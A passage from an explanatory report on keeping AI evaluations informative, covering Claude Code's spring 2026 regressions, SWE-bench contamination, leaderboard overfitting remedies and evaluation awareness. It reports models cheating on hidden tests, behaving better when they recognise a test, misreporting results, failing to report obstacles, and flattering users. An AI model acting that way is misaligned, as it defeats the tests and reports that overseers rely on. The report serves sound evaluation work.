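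Anthropic also describes a session left idle for an hour as a corner case, but for some users it was ordinary. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's account, estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones, and counted 11 of them open at the time. Testing on a random sample of live sessions would probably have included many that had been idle for an hour.

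The length limit was an instruction in the system prompt, meant to make the new model Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks and saw no regression in the evaluations it ran. During the April investigation, staff removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit at once.

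The account gives neither the size of that evaluation nor the number of others that showed no drop. If many evaluations were run, one such drop could be chance. The same drop in two models makes that less likely, though both were tested on the same tasks. Anthropic was sensible not to wait for stronger evidence, because a one-line change to a prompt is easy to reverse.

### What the users' complaints contributed

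Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. The company says it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

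The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD. VentureBeat reports that on 2 April she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and argued that the agent could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Her analysis was much like a developer's comparison with a stored baseline, except that a customer had kept the records. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), the number of files Claude read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, starting in mid-February.

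None of Anthropic's three changes had happened by mid-February, so they cannot have started the decline. The audit blamed a setting introduced that month, but Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, replying as bcherny, explained that the setting only hid the reasoning and did not reduce it. Opus 4.6 also came to Claude Code in February, and a new model may read fewer files without any fault. The sessions all came from a single compiler project, and reading less before an edit is only indirect evidence of worse code. The audit gave Anthropic good reason to investigate, but it could not identify the cause.

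Other outside figures were weaker evidence of a decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites a security company's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks, only one percentage point more than the much older Opus 4.1. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's first statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some customers cancelled their subscriptions. When a company dismisses complaints, users are also less likely to send the detailed reports it needs.

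### Which checks would have caught the faults

The costs in this table are rough estimates and do not come from the companies.

| Fault | What failed | Check that would probably have caught it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | No test for the property | A few hundred prompts that invite flattery, run on the old and new versions | One or two weeks to write and check the prompts |
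| Lower reasoning effort | A known loss judged acceptable | A random group of users left on high effort for comparison | Long waits for that group, and a few weeks' delay |
| Deleted reasoning | A tested configuration unlike the released one | A software test that sends several messages after a simulated idle hour, on the public build with customers' settings | A few days' work, then seconds per run |
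| Length limit | A suite that was too narrow | The broader suite, run before release | About 1,400 agent runs |

The judgement about sycophancy depends least on hindsight, because OpenAI already knew of the risk. A simple test could present the same weak business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether the model praises it more when it is the user's. But such a test might have missed flattery that builds up over a long conversation, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A bad result might not have stopped the release either, because OpenAI was then using its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

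OpenAI could have taken an easier precaution even without knowing what to look for. It could have delayed the release for a few days and asked the uneasy testers to collect the answers that bothered them. Other people could then have compared those answers with the old model's without knowing which model had written which.

Anthropic already had the relevant measurement for the lower effort setting but misjudged how much its users would mind, which more test cases would not have corrected. Keeping a random group of users on the old setting would have shown whether complaints were more common on medium effort, and helped separate the setting's effect from noise. If complaints had risen equally in both groups, the cause would have been something else, such as press coverage or another change. This comparison works only if the company records which setting each complaint came from.

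Hindsight matters most for the fault that deleted reasoning. The test in the table is easy to describe now, but its author would have had to think of checking the second and third messages after the pause. Hindsight also weakens Anthropic's evidence that a better automated reviewer would have found the error. When the company later ran its Code Review tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the error and Opus 4.6 did not, but by then the staff knew which change was faulty and supplied the other code repositories needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 was also released three weeks after the faulty code.

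Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes an automated reviewer that already ran on nearly every proposed change inside the company, so simply having one was not enough. According to ClaudeOfficial, the company's Reddit account, a review typically costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes. If the review finds the fault, that is very little compared with two weeks of a forgetful product.

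Live monitoring might have been better protection. Anthropic believes that deleting the reasoning also caused cache misses, which would explain why some users used up their allowances unusually fast. A daily chart of cache misses, with previously idle sessions shown separately, would probably have shown a jump soon after 26 March. The company already manages its cache use carefully, so the chart would have taken little extra work. But nobody knew in advance to separate idle sessions.

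To catch the loss from the length limit, Anthropic only had to run more of its evaluations, even if it didn't suspect that line. The cost depends on how small a loss it wants to detect. If the 3% means three percentage points and about 8% of results change between versions, as in the invented shop's comparison, a reliable test needs about 700 cases, or 1,400 runs to try both versions on each case. Bhardwaj estimates that an agent run costs $5 to $15, so the test would cost $7,000 to $21,000. Testing every line of a long prompt separately would cost many times more, so a team might do that only after a test of the whole prompt shows a loss.

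### Whether the promised changes worked

In April 2026 Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact build customers get. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the agent less capable. Later accounts suggest it has changed its practice considerably.

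In July two members of the team described their current methods to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. A designated owner must now approve every change to the system prompt, and different models get different prompts. The team turns frequent complaints into tests, such as one that checks whether the agent stops after two of five steps to ask if it should continue. It also tests its automated reviewer on code changes that caused incidents. These measures address the causes of the spring's faults fairly directly. But Cat Wu, one of the two, said that the team is not completely confident that a prompt change improves the results, and that its behavioural tests do not cover everything.

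*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) gives the closest thing to an outcome measure. Between June and September, the number of code changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more changes in total. The figures begin after the spring's faults, so they can't show an improvement over March and April, and they count only mistakes that somebody noticed and reversed.

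Wang also describes a release process in which employees try a new feature before customers do. This is useful, but it differs from having staff use the customers' build, and a period of internal use had already failed to reveal the caching fault. One user claimed that the length instructions stayed in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. InfoQ treats that user's workaround as confirmation that the length limit had done harm. But the workaround addressed five supposed faults at once, so its success is weak evidence about any one of them.

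Complaints have continued after later releases. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that users of Opus 5, released in July 2026, objected that it buried its answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug. These complaints concern a new model, so they are little help in judging whether Anthropic now handles prompt changes better. Maier also objects more broadly that nobody outside the company can check its comparisons between versions. The same objection applies to most of the evidence that the new release checks work.

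OpenAI now measures more kinds of misbehaviour. For example, it tested whether GPT-6.2 failed to report obstacles. It released the GPT-6.2 models despite the regression. This is compatible with its 2025 promise to treat deception as a possible reason to block a release, but it shows that a measured regression does not always stop a release.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT flatters people less. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, reports that some users found it as sycophantic as ever, while the journalist's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests by one person can't settle the matter. In October, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article, said OpenAI was still working on getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when it should. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report from November,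 summarises a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. The study covers language models in general, so it can't isolate the effect of OpenAI's new checks.

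## Keeping the tests informative

A test suite can become less informative even if nobody changes it. New versions of the system may pass every test, or may have seen the answers in training. Developers may have tuned the system to the suite, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Scores can be high in all these situations, so a team has to check for each one separately.

### When every version passes

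Suppose the invented shop's agent improves until it fails only 5 of its 430 test cases. The shop can then no longer use the suite to show that a new candidate is better. Under the exact test for paired results, at least six cases must change, all in the same direction, for the probability of such a result by chance to fall below 5%, and the candidate can gain only five. A saturated suite like this can still detect losses, which is all a regression suite has to do, but it can't guide further improvement.

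OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company dropped two tests of how well a model resists injected instructions because recent models had saturated them. On newer tests, resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Near the top of the scale, the failure rate is more useful than the success rate, as long as there are enough trials to measure it. At 0.21%, the shop would expect about one failure in its 430 cases.

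The usual fix is to write harder cases. The shop could also score the existing ones more strictly, counting a case as passed only if the agent passes it in all five trials or in several wordings, as Kelly and colleagues did with their families of questions.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Scores can also level off well below 100%, which makes it harder to tell whether the models or the tests are at fault. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each comes from a resolved bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to repair the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. To select the problems, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates.

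OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

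In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so any working repair that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one project had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

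The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

Some models also passed problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. The problems and their solutions are public, so they easily end up in training data.

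OpenAI looked for more such leakage by having GPT-5 question other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. It gave GPT-5 the problem's description, correct repair and tests. All three models questioned (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem in some cases. Gemini produced the repair and its line numbers from only a problem's identifier. GPT-5 could have revealed the answers in its questions, so a judge model checked the strongest examples for hints. These examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

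OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same method had found less leakage, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. This was possible partly because some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to reject an incomplete repair.

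OpenAI advises protecting public test files with a password and adding canary strings, unique markers that let developers filter the files out of training data. Both measures depend on other people's cooperation. Keeping the tests private is safer, and OpenAI now favours tests that experts write from scratch.

The invented shop's suite is private, but its answers could leak into the agent's prompt. A developer might paste the conversation from EX-061, the duplicate lamp refund, into the prompt as an example of what to avoid. The agent would then pass EX-061 even if it handled other duplicate refunds as badly as before. The shop can search the prompt and any stored memory for text from the test cases. It can also write a variant of EX-061 with a different item and an earlier refund by post, and see whether the agent still passes.

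A test can also leak while it is running. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model exploited its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite, and extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating, so a stored result should include a note of the method used. The shop should keep its expected results and graders where the agent cannot read them.

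### How choosing a winner inflates its score

Even without leakage, picking the highest-scoring of many versions on the same suite can overstate the winner's pass rate. Suppose the shop's developers write 20 versions of a prompt, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and run each once on the same 400 cases. If any two versions differ on 32 cases, as in the earlier comparison, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.41 points. Dividing by √2 gives a standard deviation of 1 point for the random error in each version's score. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the winner will typically score about 92% instead of 90%. With 100 versions, the average inflation is 2.5 points.

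Running the winning version again on cases that weren't used to choose it gives an unbiased score. But developers often look at that score, adjust the prompt and run the same cases again, which biases the new score too.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how repeated submissions can inflate a test score. Suppose someone submits 100 lists of random answers to a test of 400 yes-or-no cases, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list will score about 61% on those 400 cases and about 50% on any others. This happens because the lists kept agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

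For k candidates and n cases, the largest error in the scores grows roughly as follows:

candidates fixed in advance: √(log k / n)

each candidate chosen after seeing earlier scores, at worst: √(k / n)

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the first error by about 1.7 and the second by 10.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both of the best-known remedies limit how much developers learn from each run. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout, a hidden set of data that developers can consult only through an algorithm. One version, Thresholdout, lets developers use an open set freely. When they want to check a result, the algorithm compares the result's average on the open set with its average on the hidden set. Developers receive only a confirmation if the two averages are close, and an estimate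 with random noise added if they are far apart.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for releasing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. Here the noise keeps the answers from depending too much on any one test case. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of hidden cases, n, as long as the developers overfit no more than about n² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the limit on overfitting as a weakness and offers an alternative that can test more kinds of hypothesis.

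The proof assumes that the hidden cases are an independent random sample of the cases that matter. It gives only growth rates, so a shop with 130 hidden cases can't use it to work out how many prompts it can safely try. With so few cases, a pass rate of 90% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the algorithm would have to ignore fairly large gaps. The shop can still apply the principle by letting developers see only whether a candidate passed the hidden part.

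The Ladder is simpler, and was designed for competitions in which teams submit many entries and a public leaderboard displays each team's best. It works like this:

1. Store the best score so far.
2. Score the new entry on the hidden cases.
3. If it beats the best score by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

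The competitor therefore learns nothing from small lucky gains. The number of published improvements is also limited, since each must exceed the margin. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin, the error in the published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), however the competitor chooses the entries. The guarantee covers only the best score so far. Scoring every entry accurately would be harder, and probably infeasible past a certain number of entries.

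Another version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference, so nobody has to choose it. For the invented shop, where 32 of 400 cases changed, a candidate would need at least six more passes than the best so far. When Blum and Hardt attacked this version with random entries, as in the example above, its published score rose only slightly, while an ordinary leaderboard's score became badly inflated. They also reran 1,785 real entries from a competition hosted by the website Kaggle. The rankings hardly changed, which suggests that the Ladder does little harm when there is little overfitting to prevent.

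A competitor with many accounts can get around the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several development teams that each have their own Ladder on the same suite would face a similar problem.

The Ladder is also unsuitable as a release check because it publishes the old best score for any candidate that fails to improve, including one that is much worse. It could help the shop choose among prompts, but the shop would then need to fully compare the winner with the current version.

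### How much overfitting happens in practice

Most studies of heavily reused benchmarks have found much less overfitting than the worst case allows. Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to make new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), which reviews this work, attributes the drops largely to differences between the old and new images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones, even though the newer models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old set.

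A large study of Kaggle competitions also found little overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at automatic searches for the best training settings. In about 40% of searches, the final choice did worse on new data than an earlier one, though the loss was usually modest.

These results have several plausible explanations. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so luck creates smaller differences between their scores. In the shop's example, testing 20 prompts inflates the winner's score by 1.9 points, but would inflate it by 2.8 if the prompts' errors were independent. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that overfitting is also harder when each question has many possible answers. Blum and Hardt suggest that careful researchers behave rather like the Ladder anyway, because they pay attention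 only to clear improvements.

A small company testing an agent has less of this protection. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images. With only 400 cases and the same number of candidates, the worst-case formula gives an error 11 times as large. Many of the company's cases also have only two possible outcomes, paying or not paying. Its developers read the failed conversations too, and learn far more from them than a researcher does from one accuracy figure. They should keep reading them because this is how they find faults, but a case no longer counts as hidden once they have studied its failures.

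### Agents that recognise a test

A test suite can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even if the suite is private, hard and free of overfitting. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

Such remarks have become common. They appeared in 41.1% of samples when Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before its release in September 2026, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, the share was 50.6%. OpenAI reports that, partly for this reason, Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in these tests substantial evidence either way. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness, according to Mowshowitz's summary of its system card.

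More realistic tests reduce the problem. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. GPT-6 Astra also had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check that awareness did not explain the improvement, OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, and found a slightly larger reduction of about 57%. This is a good check that any team with access to the models' reasoning could copy, but it can't rule out awareness that a model never writes down.

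One direct experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of trials without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a developer who compared the two versions on a test that was obviously a test would greatly overestimate how much the behaviour had improved.

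A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make its behaviour look worse. The UK's AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects during simulated security exercises, and that it sometimes correctly noticed flaws in the simulation. The model may have attacked only because it had worked out that the projects weren't real, in which case the results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. AISI had not yet determined whether this was the reason when OpenAI published the findings.

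The invented shop can remove obvious clues, such as a customer called "Test User" or order numbers that all begin with 999. It can then run its 140 excluded requests with and without a line saying the request is a test. If the agent pays more often without the line, the stored result probably overstates how well the agent follows the policy with customers. In that case, the monthly sample of live requests is better evidence.

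### Owners, repairs and retirement

These checks take regular work, and somebody has to be responsible for it. Anthropic's guide gives the example of Descript, which makes video-editing software. Descript's product team defines the criteria that language models use to grade its editing agent, and people periodically check those grades. The company regularly runs one suite for quality and a separate one for regressions.

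In the invented shop, every case already has an owning team. The shop could also name one person to look after the whole suite, preferably someone who doesn't write the agent's prompts and so has no stake in a high score. This person would read all the failed conversations and 20 randomly chosen successful ones once a quarter, and again whenever the returns policy or the model changes.

Passing results need checking because a weak grader can accept a bad answer. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified would have missed most such cases, since it covered only problems that a model had failed. Whoever reviews a transcript also has to compare the conversation with the records of what happened. When peralice skimmed trials that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had reported different numbers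 from those in its code.

A larger team can automate part of the search. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI used software to examine the instructions, tests and past attempts, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task, forming their own judgement before using the software's analysis, and classed 249 as broken. The difference suggests that the automated process missed some broken tasks. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the real number could be higher.

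The shop's rules for individual cases could look like this:

| What the owner finds (invented example) | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| The grader rejects a good answer | Repair the grader and regrade the stored trials |
| A new returns policy changes the right answer | Retire the case and write a new one |
| Two cases test the same thing | Keep the one with the clearer criteria |
| The prompt contains the answer | Use the case only for development, and write a replacement |
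| Every version has passed for a year | Run it less often, but keep it if a claim in the safety case depends on it |

The table omits difficulty because a team that could retire the cases its agent keeps failing could raise its score without improving the agent. Someone other than the agent's developers should approve each retirement. The retired case should stay in version control, along with the reason for retiring it, so that the shop can still understand its old results. After any of these changes, the shop rebaselines as described earlier.

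### A fixed core and a refreshed part

This maintenance makes old and new scores harder to compare. A suite that never changes keeps scores comparable, but its cases gradually become too easy, too familiar or irrelevant to what customers now ask. Many teams therefore keep some cases fixed and replace others.

The invented shop could keep 300 of its 430 cases as a fixed core and use the other 130 for everyday development. Each quarter, staff would write 130 new cases from recent customer requests and hide them from the developers. They would test release candidates on the core and the hidden cases, then add the hidden cases to the development set at the end of the quarter. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends the same kind of rotation for a series of competitions.

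Testing small edits on only the 130 development cases also saves money. If a conversation costs $0.20, one trial of these cases costs $26, or $1,560 for 60 edits a month. Five trials of all 430 cases cost $430, or $25,800 for the same 60 edits, so the shop does the full run only when it has a candidate worth releasing.

The hidden cases can reveal overfitting if the shop runs the old version on them too. If a candidate leads version 1.2 by 4 points on the core but is level with it on the hidden cases, the gain may exist only on cases the developers had seen. If the shop ran only the candidate, a lower score on the hidden cases than on the core would be weaker evidence, because the hidden cases might be harder. With 130 cases, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the shop would have to combine results from several quarters before drawing a firm conclusion.

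As long as the old version still runs, the shop can compare it with a candidate on any cases, including new ones. It needs the fixed core mainly for comparisons with versions it can no longer run, for which it has only the stored results. The core therefore shouldn't be too small. A 95% interval for the difference between versions extends about 3.2 points either way with 300 cases and about 5.5 points with 100, and the wider interval would hide much of the gradual loss that the core is meant to detect.

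The evidence for combining fixed and fresh cases is mostly indirect. Results on the new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets showed that an old, fixed test can rank systems correctly for years, but its absolute scores may not hold even on new data collected in the same way. This supports using a fixed core to compare versions and fresh cases to test claims with an absolute limit, such as the shop's limit of 5 wrongful payments in 100. SWE-bench Verified is the main example of the risk of relying on a fixed set alone, particularly a public one.

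In its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran a fixed set of attacks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The fixed attacks favoured the new model because OpenAI had chosen them for their success against older ones. To check whether the improvement was general, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also tried different attackers that adapt over several turns, and GPT-6 Astra again did better than earlier models. These results support OpenAI's claim of a real improvement more strongly than the fixed attacks alone could. But this is one company's experience, not a controlled comparison of fixed, refreshed and mixed suites, so the right proportion of fixed cases remains a matter of judgement.
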